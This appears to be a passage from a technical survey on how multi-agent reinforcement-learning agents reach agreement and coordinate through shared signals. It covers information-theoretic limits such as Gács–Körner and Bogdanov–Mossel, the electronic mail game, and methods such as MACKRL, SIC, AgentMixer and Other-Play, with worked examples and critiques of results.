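Agents with different views disagree less often if they share a random seed. Suppose one agent gives "north first" a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.5. If each draws privately, they choose differently half the time. If both use the same random number between 0 and 1, and choose "north first" when it falls below their own probability, they differ only when it lies between 0.5 and 0.6, which is a tenth of the time. MACKRL used a version of this rule for longer lists of actions. A more demanding method, due to Holenstein, guarantees that the agents disagree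 with probability at most 2d/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the two distributions (here 0.1). Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe (2019), in *Communication for Generating Correlation*, note that this is within a factor of two of the lowest probability possible, even for someone who knew both distributions.

MACKRL's score fell gradually as p rose, and the researchers regard p = 0.1 as already extreme for this game. But the game lasts only one step. In a longer task, a pair with an independent 1 per cent chance of disagreeing at each step has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps without a mismatch.

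Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also ran MACKRL on three early SMAC maps, 2s3z, 3m and 8m. At the time, QMIX was the leading method on all three. MACKRL learned faster than QMIX and reached a similar win rate. It also learned faster and reached better final performance than Central-V, a central-critic method with the same settings that doesn't use common knowledge. On 2s3z, the pair controllers learned to delegate mostly when few enemies were in the pair's common knowledge, and to choose jointly when there were more. This pattern is better evidence for the mechanism than the win rates, since open-loop agents can also win on that map.

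### Noisy readings of a hidden bit

COLA's agents have no common-knowledge function that guarantees a match, and small errors quickly add up. Suppose the northern and southern queues at the junction are equally likely to be the longer one, and each car's camera misidentifies the longer queue a tenth of the time, independently of the other. The cars agree with probability 0.82, because both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

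A signal with 32 classes, the number COLA used on its harder maps, can carry five such bits. If the bits and the errors are all independent, two cars agree on all five with probability 0.82⁵, or about 0.37. Agreement also becomes less likely as agents are added. Five cars all agree on one bit with probability 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 0.59, and on all five bits with probability of about 0.07. COLA's loss compares agents in pairs, and any two of these five cars still agree on a given bit 82 per cent of the time, so average pairwise agreement can be high even when the whole team often fails to agree.

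These numbers are not predictions for COLA. Real errors are rarely independent. Fog can mislead both cameras in the same way, and the cars would then agree more often but both be wrong. Through training, the cars can also learn to avoid noisy bits by encoding something easier to agree on, such as the time step.

### The limit on exact agreement

In 1973, Gács and Körner worked out when two observers can extract the same information from different data. Their idea can be shown with a graph that has all of agent A's possible observations on the left, all of agent B's on the right, and a line between any two that can occur together. If the agents assign each observation a class and must never disagree, two observations joined by a line must get the same class. All observations in a connected piece of the graph must then share one class, so the agents can use at most as many classes as there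 are pieces.

Suppose cars A and B each count a queue and may be off by one. If the true length is 5, A may count 4 and B may count 6. If it is 7, A may count 8 and B may again count 6. Repeating this step links every count to every other, so the only signal the cars can derive from their counts and always agree on is a constant one. A two-colour lamp that both cars always read correctly would split the graph of linked counts into two pieces, one for each colour, and allow two classes.

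These pieces also determine what the agents have common knowledge of. In the formal terms of *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015), an event is common knowledge if it includes every possibility in the piece that contains the actual one.

Perfect agreement on one observation is a harsh standard, and one might hope that agents could do better by pooling many observations and tolerating rare errors. The Gács–Körner theorem rules this out. Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, considers two agents who receive n independent pairs of observations (X, Y). The common information C is the highest rate, in bits per pair, at which both can extract the same signal Z. Formally, for every ε > 0 there must be some n and Z with:

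H(Z) > n(C − ε), H(Z | Xⁿ) < nε, H(Z | Yⁿ) < nε

Here H(Z) is the entropy of Z, its information content in bits, and the other two terms measure how uncertain an agent remains about Z after seeing only its own observations. The theorem states that C is zero unless the graph splits into separate pieces. C equals the mutual information of X and Y, the usual measure of how much one reveals about the other, only if X and Y are independent within each piece.

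The core of the proof for the first claim assumes that, once either observation is known, the other adds nothing about Z. Then the probabilities for Z cannot change when only A's observation changes, or when only B's does. In a connected graph, a series of such single changes leads from any possible pair of observations to any other. Z therefore has the same probabilities for every possible pair and carries no information about what either agent saw.

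In the noisy-bit example, all four combinations of readings can occur, so the graph is connected and the common information is zero, even though the two readings have about 0.32 bits of mutual information. If the cars could send messages, however, one could convey its whole record of readings to the other using about 0.68 bits per reading, by a result in the survey by Sudan and colleagues. The other car's own readings would supply the rest.

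Neural networks can learn to find exact common factors when they exist. In *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022) trained encoders on pairs of images that shared some features, such as an object's shape, but differed in others, such as the colour of the walls. The training loss rewarded the system for reconstructing both images and penalised differences between the codes meant for the shared features. The system correctly separated the shared features from the rest. However, the researchers built the pairs so that these features matched exactly, and agents with noisy sensors cannot count on exact matches.

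### How much approximate agreement is possible

Agents can still sometimes agree on a signal of fixed size when the rate is zero, and in 1975 Witsenhausen determined how often they can do so for one bit. His result uses the maximal correlation ρ, the highest correlation obtainable between any function of A's observation and any function of B's. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (2013) restates his result that, as the number of independent pairs of observations grows, the probability of agreeing on a bit can approach 1 only if ρ = 1. The bit must remain uncertain, since agents can always agree on a constant.

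In the noisy-bit example, the two readings differ 18 per cent of the time, so ρ = 1 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.64. *Decidability of Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* (2016) gives a bound under which no two fair bits that the agents compute can have a higher correlation than ρ, however many readings they use. A correlation of 0.64 corresponds to agreement 82 per cent of the time, which the cars already reach by using their first reading. If each car instead takes a majority vote over readings of many different hidden bits, the cars agree less often, because a few errors can easily tip a close vote. The correlation then falls towards (2/π) arcsin ρ, a limit given in *When Majority Fails* (2026). Here that limit is about 0.44, which corresponds to agreement 72 per cent of the time.

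This limit applies when each reading is of a new hidden bit. Agents can agree more often if they read the same bit repeatedly. If each car takes three independent readings of one queue and goes with the majority, its error rate falls from 10 to 2.8 per cent, and the cars agree about 95 per cent of the time. Memory can therefore help agents agree about things that change slowly, provided their errors don't repeat.

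For larger signals, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources*, prove a sharper limit. Two agents receive strings of fair bits that differ in each place with probability ε, and each computes k bits of output from its own string. If the outputs are uniformly distributed, then for any strategy:

P(all k bits agree) ≤ 2^(−kε/(1 − ε))

For K = 2ᵏ equally common classes, the right-hand side is K^(−ε/(1 − ε)). The proof uses an inequality about noise. If a set of strings has probability p, the chance that both agents' strings fall in it is at most p^(1/(1 − ε)). Summing this over the K classes, each with p = 1/K, gives the bound. Noise reduces agreement most in small classes, because it is more likely to move one agent's string out of them.

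The ε in this theorem is how often the two copies differ from each other, so the noisy-bit example has ε = 0.18 rather than 0.1. The limits are then:

| Classes (K) | Bits (k) | Agreement when each agent outputs its first k bits | Upper limit for any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Better training could thus raise agreement on 32 equally common classes from 0.37 to at most 0.47, if the agents had only these noisy copies. Bogdanov and Mossel construct a strategy that comes close to the limit for long outputs. The agents agree in advance on a set of reference strings, and each outputs the label of the one nearest to its own string. But at this noise level, the agreement they guarantee for the strategy exceeds that of the simple method only once outputs reach around 160 bits, so the guarantee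 is no use for a signal with a few dozen classes.

The theorem limits how finely agents can divide their observations, but it doesn't determine the best value of K. Its general form replaces k with a quantity determined by the most common output, so agents that put most situations in one class can agree far more often, even with 32 classes available. However, their signal is less informative. COLA's centring discourages a dominant class, which prevents collapse but also makes disagreement more likely when views are noisy.

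Partial agreement may also be useful. In the five-bit example, the cars agree on 4.1 bits on average, and Bogdanov and Mossel note that no strategy improves on that average. Cars whose policies responded to each bit separately could still coordinate on most bits. COLA's policies receive a single class label, in which a mismatch on one bit looks the same as a mismatch on all five.

### The electronic mail game

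How much the remaining doubt matters depends on the task and on the agents' incentives. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, describes a case where any shortfall from common knowledge prevents coordination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives a version in which two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. There is a 0.51 probability that both should choose A; otherwise, both should choose B. Only Lizzi learns which it is. If both should choose B, her computer automatically sends Joanna a message, Joanna's computer confirms receipt, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

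In this example, both players get 2 if both choose the right action, and 0 if both choose the wrong one. If they choose differently, the one who chose B loses 3 and the other gets 1. Each message gets lost with probability 0.1.

In the A situation, Lizzi chooses A, which gives her a higher payoff whatever Joanna does. If Joanna has received nothing, the probability that Lizzi's computer sent nothing is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.049), or about 0.91, so Joanna chooses A too. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation, either the message got lost (probability 0.1) or the confirmation did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The first is slightly more likely, at 53 per cent, and in that case Joanna chooses A. Lizzi would therefore lose at least 0.63 on average by choosing B and cannot lose anything by choosing A, so she chooses A.

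The same argument then applies to Joanna after one confirmation, to Lizzi after two messages, and so on without end. Even after a hundred messages, both players choose A, although they both know that B is right and each knows that the other knows it, through many levels. If the situation were common knowledge, both could safely choose B.

Several assumptions behind this result don't hold for learning agents. Rubinstein's players follow every step of the reasoning, and each must be certain that the other does too. A trained policy doesn't reason this way unless training happens to produce that behavior. Its training also includes few exchanges that break off after exactly forty messages, so it may treat them much like exchanges of thirty-nine or forty-one.

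Rubinstein's players also choose separately, each for their own benefit, while centralised training can adjust both policies to raise a single team reward. Suppose that reward is the sum of the two payoffs. Lizzi could choose B whenever the situation calls for it, whether or not she receives a confirmation, and Joanna could choose B whenever she has received a message. In the B situation, this earns the team 3.4 on average, against 0 if both always choose A. Neither player could raise the team's reward by deviating, even when Lizzi has received no confirmation. If Lizzi cared only about her own payoff, she would switch to A in that case, and the arrangement would break down. Agents with separate rewards therefore resemble Rubinstein's players more closely than a team does, particularly if they can tell when their partner may have missed the signal.

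## How a shared signal changes joint action

Agents that agree on a signal can follow joint policies that agents acting independently cannot. For a team with a single reward, though, the best of these policies is usually no better than the best independent one, and a signal that agents infer for themselves adds no new policies. If an inferred signal helps a team, it probably does so by making good policies easier to learn. A random signal is more clearly useful against an opponent who can exploit predictable behaviour.

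### Matching a central controller

Chen and colleagues compare two kinds of team whose members all see the state s. A central controller can assign any probabilities to the joint actions in each state, whereas independent agents can produce only products of their separate policies. The controller can produce all of those products too, and the junction example shows that it can also produce joint policies that independent agents cannot.

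Signal Instructed Coordination (SIC), the method that Chen and colleagues propose, shows every agent the same random signal z. Each agent's policy becomes πᵢ(aᵢ | s, z), and the proof assumes that z settles every agent's action. For each joint action a, the proof sets aside one signal value zₐ that tells all agents to play their parts of a. With π for the controller's policy, it gives this value the probability:

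P(zₐ) = π(a | s)

This step does not work as written. The signal carries no information about the state, so the left side is the same in every state, while the right side can vary. Suppose the controller lets the northern car go first 50 per cent of the time in light traffic and 90 per cent of the time when the northern queue is long. A signal value meaning "north first" would then need a probability of 0.5 in one state and 0.9 in the other.

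The conclusion still holds if the meaning of the signal can depend on the state. Let z be a random number between 0 and 1. In light traffic, both cars read any value below 0.5 as "north first". When the northern queue is long, they read any value below 0.9 that way. The team matches the controller in both states, even though the distribution of z stays the same. In general, for each state s, the agents divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, with a piece of length π(a | s) for each joint action a, and play the joint action whose piece contains z.

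This is an instance of a general result in information theory. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (2017) shows that, under a mild condition, any random quantity Y can be written as a function of another random quantity X and a third quantity Z that is independent of X. Here X is the state, Y the joint action and Z the signal. With finitely many states and actions, the signal can be discrete. The example has cuts at 0.5 and 0.9, so three signal values with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 are enough.

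The gap is therefore in the proof, not the method. SIC's signal is a continuous vector, and its policy networks also take the state as input, so they can learn to interpret the signal differently in each state. But SIC draws the signal z only once per episode. If the agents' policies depend only on the state s and z, the team makes the same choice every time it returns to a state during that episode, whereas a controller could draw a new choice each time.

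### When the agents see different things

The repaired argument also needs all agents to see the same state, or they will not divide the interval in the same way. Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out what is possible when each agent has a private history. With a random signal that has distribution q, the agents can produce any joint policy of the form:

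π(a | h) = Σ q(z) π₁(a₁ | h₁, z) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ, z)

where the sum runs over the values of z. These are exactly the mixtures of independent policies, and they fall well short of what a controller can do. A controller that receives both cameras' images can stop car A when only car B sees an ambulance coming. No random signal makes this possible, because it contains nothing about what B saw.

Gardiner and colleagues prove that the main sets of joint policies form a strict hierarchy, in which each set contains the one before it and more:

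| Joint policies | What they require while the agents act |
|---|---|
| Independent | Only each agent's own history |
| Shared randomness | A random signal that all agents see |
| Shared entanglement | Linked quantum systems, one per agent, which the agents measure separately |
| Non-signalling | No group's action probabilities depend on what the other agents observed |
| All | Full communication |

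Quantum entanglement gives a clean example of what shared randomness cannot do. Two agents each receive a private random bit. They must give the same answer unless both bits are 1, in which case their answers must differ. A deterministic pair can succeed in at most three of the four cases, or 75 per cent of the time. Shared random numbers do not raise that limit, because each draw only selects one of the deterministic plans. Agents with entangled particles can reach about 85 per cent, still without exchanging any information. Gardiner and colleagues trained agents that found strategies of this kind by trial and error, first in one-round games and then in a task where several routers send jobs to several servers.

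### Why a team rarely needs randomness

The same reasoning applies to any team with one reward. If V(z) is the expected reward of the plan that the agents follow when the signal is z, the team's expected reward is:

V = Σ q(z) V(z)

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the team loses nothing by always following the plan with the highest V(z) and ignoring the signal. The same reasoning applies to private randomness. This is why, as noted earlier, a Dec-POMDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) proves this for tasks with a finite number of steps.

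This assumes that the team may use whichever plan is best. Shared randomness can help when there is a limit on the team's average behaviour. Suppose three plans use none, half or all of a battery and earn 0, 3 and 10, and average use must not exceed half. The middle plan earns 3, while a shared coin toss between the other two earns 5 on average. *Entanglement improves coordination in distributed systems* (2026) derives that, when only the average has to meet a constraint of this type, mixing raises the best payoff to the concave envelope of the deterministic payoffs, the curve made by bridging any dips with straight lines. It also finds that shared randomness gives no advantage if every plan in the mixture must meet the constraint exactly.

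Limited memory is a more common reason for a shared signal to help. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives an example with two agents, two actions and two states that the agents cannot tell apart. The team earns R if both agents choose A in the first state or both choose B in the second, and loses R otherwise. If agents without memory each toss a private coin, they choose the right pair a quarter of the time and lose R/2 per step on average. No independent memoryless policy does better from both starting states. If the agents share a coin, they always choose the same action, so they are right half the time and break even on average.

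One bit of memory per agent does even better than a shared signal. If the agents know the starting state, they can alternate between AA and BB and earn R at every step. The paper proves that, when the starting state is known, enough extra memory can always replace the shared signal without loss, but it does not establish how much memory is needed. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) therefore treats correlation as a way to get more out of a small memory.

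### What an inferred class can add

A class that an agent infers for itself does even less for the set of possible policies. In COLA, the class is a fixed function of the agent's observation or history, cᵢ = f(hᵢ), once training has ended. A policy that uses both is then still a policy that uses only the history:

πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ, f(hᵢ)) = π′ᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Every team that uses inferred classes behaves identically to some possible team without them. The classes do not act as shared randomness, so COLA's agents remain in the smallest set in the table. The only exception is a policy network that has access to less information than the consensus network, such as one without memory that receives a class based on past observations.

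If the classes produce the gains that Xu and colleagues report, they must therefore do so mainly through learning. This could happen in at least two ways.

A shared signal changes joint action partly by improving the features each agent learns. An agent's reward gives it little information about which parts of its observation matter, particularly early in training. The consensus loss uses teammates' observations to identify what the agents' views have in common, and it provides this feedback at every step. The agent could have learned the same features from reward alone, but it might have taken much longer.

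A shared signal can also change joint action by making it easier to select among equilibria. A team may have several stable ways to act, some much worse than others, and agents that explore separately can get stuck in a bad one, as in the game that Zhao and colleagues use to explain CMAT. A class that all agents share could help them get out, as CMAT's consensus does, by letting them try a different joint plan under each class.

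None of Xu and colleagues' tests separates the two explanations. The following comparison would come closer, with the same policy network and training time in each version:

| Version | Features learned from teammates' views | Matching labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes |
| The consensus loss trains the policy network's own hidden layers, but the policy receives no class | Yes | No |
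| All agents receive the same random class | No | Yes |
| Each agent receives a class from a network trained only on its own observations | No | No |

Features would be the more likely explanation if the version without a class input kept most of the gain, and the matching label would be more likely if the random class kept it. The last version tests whether any extra discrete input has the same effect. A poor result for the random class would be harder to interpret, because a random label can help agents choose among plans but contains no information about which plan suits the situation.

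### A matching game, with and without an opponent

Suppose two agents each choose x or y, and the team earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If each agent tosses a private coin, the team averages 0.5. If both follow the same coin, the team earns 1, but it would also earn 1 if both always chose x, which needs no signal. If each agent instead follows its own noisy reading of a hidden bit, as in the earlier example where two cars agreed 82 per cent of the time, the team averages only 0.82, which is worse than always choosing x.

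The reading becomes useful when the right action depends on the situation. Suppose the team earns 1 only if both agents choose the action that suits the longer queue. "Always x" now earns 0.5 on average, while two cars that each follow their own camera are both right 81 per cent of the time. The improvement comes from the information in the observations, which the agents could use with or without a separate consensus network.

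Suppose two agents each choose x or y while an opponent guesses x or y, and the team earns 1 only if its members match and the opponent guesses the other action. An opponent who learns the convention "always x" holds the team to 0. Agents who independently choose x with probabilities p and q earn (1 − p)(1 − q) on average when the opponent guesses x, and pq when the opponent guesses y. The smaller of these is the most they can guarantee, and it is at most ¼, which they reach by each tossing a private fair coin. If they instead share a fair coin that the opponent cannot see, they always match and the opponent is wrong half the time, so they earn ½ on average.

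This is consistent with the result about deterministic policies, which treats everything outside the team as fixed. If the opponent guesses x 60 per cent of the time and never adapts, the team's best policy is "always y", which earns 0.6. Randomness helps only because a good opponent responds to the team's habits, and a shared signal lets the team be unpredictable while staying coordinated. The advantage disappears if the opponent can also read the signal, so a class inferred from a public scene would give little protection.

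### Making agents use the signal

To keep agents from ignoring the signal as noise, SIC adds a second objective, the mutual information between the signal and the joint action in a given state:

I(z; a | s) = H(z) − H(z | s, a)

H(z) is the uncertainty about the signal beforehand, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains after an observer has seen the state and the joint action. The difference is large if the observer can tell from the actions which signal the agents received.

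Computing that remaining uncertainty exactly would require the true probability of each signal given the actions, which nobody knows. SIC therefore trains an extra network, U, to reconstruct the signal, and uses the loss:

L = − E[ log U(z | s, a) ]

The loss L falls as the reconstruction improves. An imperfect reconstruction can only understate how much the actions reveal, so reducing L raises a lower bound on the mutual information. In practice, Chen and colleagues use the squared error between the real and reconstructed signals as L. The agents and U train together to maximise the usual value estimate minus αL, where α sets the weight of the reconstruction loss. After training, the agents no longer need U.

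Chen and colleagues identify three effects of this objective. It ties each agent's action to the signal, makes teammates more predictable to anyone who knows the signal, and makes the joint policy more varied. Variety is useful against an opponent, but it can lower a pure team reward whenever one joint action is clearly best. The experiments used a small weight α, between 0.0001 and 0.01, which limits this reduction.

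When agents sample their actions from a policy, gradients cannot easily pass through the sampled actions, so the implementation gives U the last hidden layers of the policy networks instead. Those layers could carry the signal without changing the actions much, which makes a low loss weaker evidence that the agents are following the signal.

### SIC's results

Chen and colleagues first tested SIC on Rock-Paper-Scissors-Well, played by two teams of two. Each agent chooses Access or Yield, and the two choices together determine the team's move. The team plays Rock if both agents yield, Well if both access, and Paper or Scissors if only one accesses, depending on which agent it is. Well beats one of the other moves and loses to two, and one of the others scores at least as high as Well against every opposing move. A centrally controlled team should therefore never play Well and should play each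 of the other three moves a third of the time.

Independent agents cannot do this. If each sometimes accesses, both will sometimes access at the same time, and the team will play Well. If one never accesses, the team has only two moves, which an opponent can exploit.

With SIC, each team received its own two-dimensional random signal. The researchers sampled 5,000 signals before and after training. Before training, each move came up about a quarter of the time, scattered across the signal space. After training, the agents had divided the space themselves into three zones, one each for Rock, Paper and Scissors, and each covering about a third of it. This is close to the best a central controller could do.

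A four-step version used four payoff tables, each with a different joint action to avoid. The agents saw only their signal and which table was in play, and were told their total reward at the end. SIC's agents again moved towards equal thirds, so they had learned to read the signal differently under different tables, as the repaired proof requires. An independent team playing against a SIC team ended up with a negative average reward.

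The result is clear evidence that the agents learned to correlate their actions, but correlation improves a team's score only slightly in this game. In the one-step game, a team whose agents act independently does best when one agent accesses 3/7 of the time and the other 1/3. It then loses an average of only 1/21 of a point per game, even to an opponent who knows those probabilities, whereas a correlated team can guarantee a draw.

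The predator-prey experiments are harder to read. Equal teams of predators and faster prey moved around two obstacles, and the predators scored whenever they touched a prey. Chen and colleagues added SIC to two central-critic methods, MADDPG and COMA, and played the trained teams against one another over ten random seeds. These are some of the predators' scores, with their spreads:

| Teams and prey | MADDPG predators | MADDPG with SIC | SIC without the loss L |
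|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2, MADDPG prey | 3.07 ± 0.65 | 3.32 ± 0.47 | 3.14 ± 0.56 |
| 2 against 2, SIC prey | 2.81 ± 0.44 | 3.15 ± 0.25 | 3.13 ± 0.44 |
| 4 against 4, MADDPG prey | 41.3 ± 3.9 | 42.2 ± 4.7 | 39.6 ± 6.6 |
| 4 against 4, SIC prey | 37.3 ± 3.7 | 41.5 ± 5.2 | 38.8 ± 6.0 |

SIC prey here are MADDPG prey with SIC added. Adding SIC to the MADDPG predators raised their average against all four types of prey at both team sizes, but the spreads overlap in all eight comparisons. The comparisons are also not independent, because several of them use the same trained predators. In the smaller games, the learning rate was 0.001 for MADDPG and 0.0005 with SIC, which could account for part of the small difference in averages.

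Chen and colleagues' claim that SIC is a stable improvement for different methods seems too strong, because COMA predators in the smaller games did worse with SIC against two of the four types of prey. Without the loss L, the signal gave MADDPG predators slightly higher averages in the smaller games but lower ones in three of the four larger comparisons. This fits the worry that agents will ignore a signal unless something makes them use it.

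A separate test replayed 10,000 games from one starting position. MADDPG predators caught MADDPG prey 3,068 times and SIC prey 2,041 times, while SIC predators caught MADDPG prey 3,806 times. The catches were also spread over more of the map with SIC. These results are consistent with SIC making teams less predictable, though a single starting position may not be typical.

### AgentMixer

If correlation mainly helps agents learn, they might need it only during training. In *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), agents explore together during training under a joint policy that sees the full state, then act independently on their own histories.

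A simpler approach would train a central expert with full information and have the agents imitate it, but this can fail badly. In one example, two agents, each either small or big, must cross through one of two passages. Each passage has room for two small agents or one big one. When the expert sees that both agents are small, it sends both through the shorter passage. Neither agent can see the other's size, so agents that imitate the expert will sometimes jam the passage. They would do better if they always took different passages. The paper calls this an asymmetric learning failure. When an agent cannot tell two states apart, imitation teaches it the average of what the expert does in each, and that average may suit neither state.

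AgentMixer trains the joint policy and the individual policies at the same time. A network called the Policy Modifier takes in the state and all the agents' policies and adjusts them into a joint policy for exploration. A consistency condition keeps the two from drifting apart:

mode of π(a | s) = ( mode of π₁(a₁ | h₁), …, mode of πₙ(aₙ | hₙ) )

The mode of the joint policy, its most probable joint action, must consist of the actions that the agents would each most probably choose alone. For continuous actions, the joint policy takes its averages from the individual policies, and the Policy Modifier sets only how far exploration strays from them. The Policy Modifier can therefore coordinate the agents' exploration, but it cannot make their most probable joint action depend on information they will not be able to see.

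Li, Zhao and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy is an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own actions. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the proof, in the extended version of *AgentMixer* (2024), defines ε as the difference in value between the best joint policy and the one that training reaches, however large that is. The proof also treats policies as equal if they have the same mode, or most likely action, even if one agent chooses that action 51 per cent of the time and another always does. Because the final agents act independently, any exact correlated equilibrium they reached would also be a Nash equilibrium.

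The climbing game, which the extended version uses as a test, makes the problem concrete. Two agents choose a row and a column, and both receive the number in that cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If the partner chooses at random, row 3 and column 3 have the best averages, so separate learners tend to start there, with a payoff of 5. They can climb to 6 and then 7 by changing one choice at a time. Both agents must switch at once to get from 7 to 11, and if only one switches, the team's payoff falls by 37 points. A team stuck at 7 still satisfies the theorem, with ε = 4.

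In the experiment, AgentMixer found the best cell, with a payoff of 11, and its final agents needed no signal to play it. MAPPO and most of the other methods got stuck on lower payoffs. MAVEN, which gives its agents a shared random variable, found the best cell only by chance. MAT, in which the second agent sees the first one's action before choosing, was the only other method to succeed. The results illustrate equilibrium selection, because independent agents could play the best policy and the methods differed in whether they found it.

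On SMACv2, the randomised StarCraft benchmark, the median win rates after ten million steps were as follows, in per cent:

| Battle | MAPPO | MAVEN | MAT | MAT-Dec | AgentMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 51 | 49 | 55 | 53 | 68 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 48 | 47 | 63 | 45 | 71 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 48 | 46 | 48 | 51 | 66 |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 40 | 36 | 32 | 52 | 47 |
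| Terran, 10 against 10 | 29 | 26 | 46 | 33 | 50 |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 38 | 46 | 52 | 36 | 52 |

MAT and its variant MAT-Dec use full state information while acting, and the other three methods do not. AgentMixer led in four of the six battles and tied in one. Its lead was clearest with five units a side. The Terran results were noisy, with standard deviations of 10 and 11 points for AgentMixer and 11 and 14 for MAT, so AgentMixer's lead over MAT there could be due to chance. MAVEN, which uses a shared variable, did not do visibly better than MAPPO in five of the six battles, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

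Missing information is unlikely to explain AgentMixer's lead. MAPPO agents that saw the full state did about as well as those with partial views, and Bae and colleagues later found that seeing the full state gave QMIX only a small gain. Better exploration is a plausible explanation, but the Policy Modifier also sees the state during training and may help the agents learn better features. Li, Zhao and colleagues did not test a modifier without the state, so their results leave open the same question as COLA's.

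AgentMixer also did well in simulated robot control, where each agent moved some of a robot's joints and saw only its own part. On the four-legged Ant robot, agents trained by plain imitation scored highly while the expert was guiding them and poorly on their own, as the passage example would predict. AgentMixer's agents scored much better than these agents and those trained by the other methods. It needs more computing time, however. On one SMACv2 map, AgentMixer took 1.7 times as long to train as MAPPO with five agents and 2.5 times as long with ten.

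## When outsiders cannot read the joint behaviour

Agents that train together can settle on habits that work well among themselves but make little sense to outsiders, such as a person watching them or an agent that learned the same task in a separate training run. Even an outsider who sees everything the team sees does not know which actions the team learned to link to which signals, and may not be able to work it out from the task.

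### Codes that could have been different

Suppose a trained pair of cars treats COLA's class 2 as "the northern queue goes first". Swapping labels 1 and 2 in the consensus network and in both cars' policies would change neither the cars' actions nor the team's reward. There are K! ways to label K classes, which is 24 for four classes and about 2.6 × 10³⁵ for 32. Training doesn't favour any of them, so knowing what class 2 means in one run doesn't help an observer interpret it in another.

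This makes the classes hard to read, but doesn't by itself make cars from different runs incompatible, because in COLA, cars don't share the labels they infer. One car could use class 2 and the other class 5 for the same situation, and both could still let the northern queue go first. The cars crash only if their runs attached different actions to the same situation. For example, "the longer queue goes first" and "the shorter queue goes first" both prevent crashes within a team, but two cars following different rules will sometimes both go.

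*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem with a small game. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and can turn on a light that Bob sees. Bob then either guesses the pet, which scores the team 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or stops for 0.5 points. Alice can also end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet himself. The researchers trained ten pairs separately by self-play, in which a team practises only with itself. Some pairs learned that "on" means dog and others that it means cat. The researchers then paired each Alice with each Bob to test agents with partners from separate runs, which is known as cross-play. About half the combinations scored 10 and the rest scored −10.

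### How a hint acquires a private meaning

Hanabi players build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, without seeing their own cards. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in a partner's hand.

The Bayesian Action Decoder, a method by Foerster and colleagues, shows how a hint can come to mean more than it says. Zaiem and Bennequin (2019), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. The players maintain a public belief, which gives the probability of each possible state of the game given only what everyone has seen. Before each move, a policy that uses only public information produces a plan, which assigns an action to every private observation the moving player might have. All players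 can compute this plan. When the player acts, the others rule out every observation that would have led to a different action:

P(f | a) ∝ 1[plan(f) = a] × P(f)

Here f is the moving player's private observation, P(f) is its probability under the public belief, and the bracketed term is 1 if the plan assigns action a to f and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the public belief gives a 30 per cent chance that your newest card is playable. Under the plan, your partner hints "red" in all those cases, and in another 10 per cent of cases for some other reason. The hint then raises the chance that the card is playable to 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent, even if the card isn't red. Zaiem and Bennequin report that agents trained with this method learned a convention like this, in which a "red" or "yellow" hint strongly encouraged the partner to play their newest card.

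A spectator who doesn't know the plan learns only which cards are red. With a copy of the trained policy, the spectator could calculate the players' public belief, because it uses no private observations. For the same reason, the players' own copies of that belief always match, which COLA cannot guarantee for its classes.

### Other-Play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method that discourages arbitrary codes. Its simplest example has ten levers. Two agents that have not trained together each choose one, and they receive its reward only if their choices match. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play learn to choose one of the nine because the reward is higher, but two agents trained separately match only a ninth of the time and average 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both chose the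 tenth lever, the only one that differs from the others.

Other-Play finds this solution by relabelling the game at random during training. If φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, and J is a pair's expected reward, the agents maximise:

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

An agent can no longer count on its partner to choose "lever 3", because the partner's lever 3 may be any of the nine. In Hanabi, each player sees the cards with the five colours relabelled by its own random permutation.

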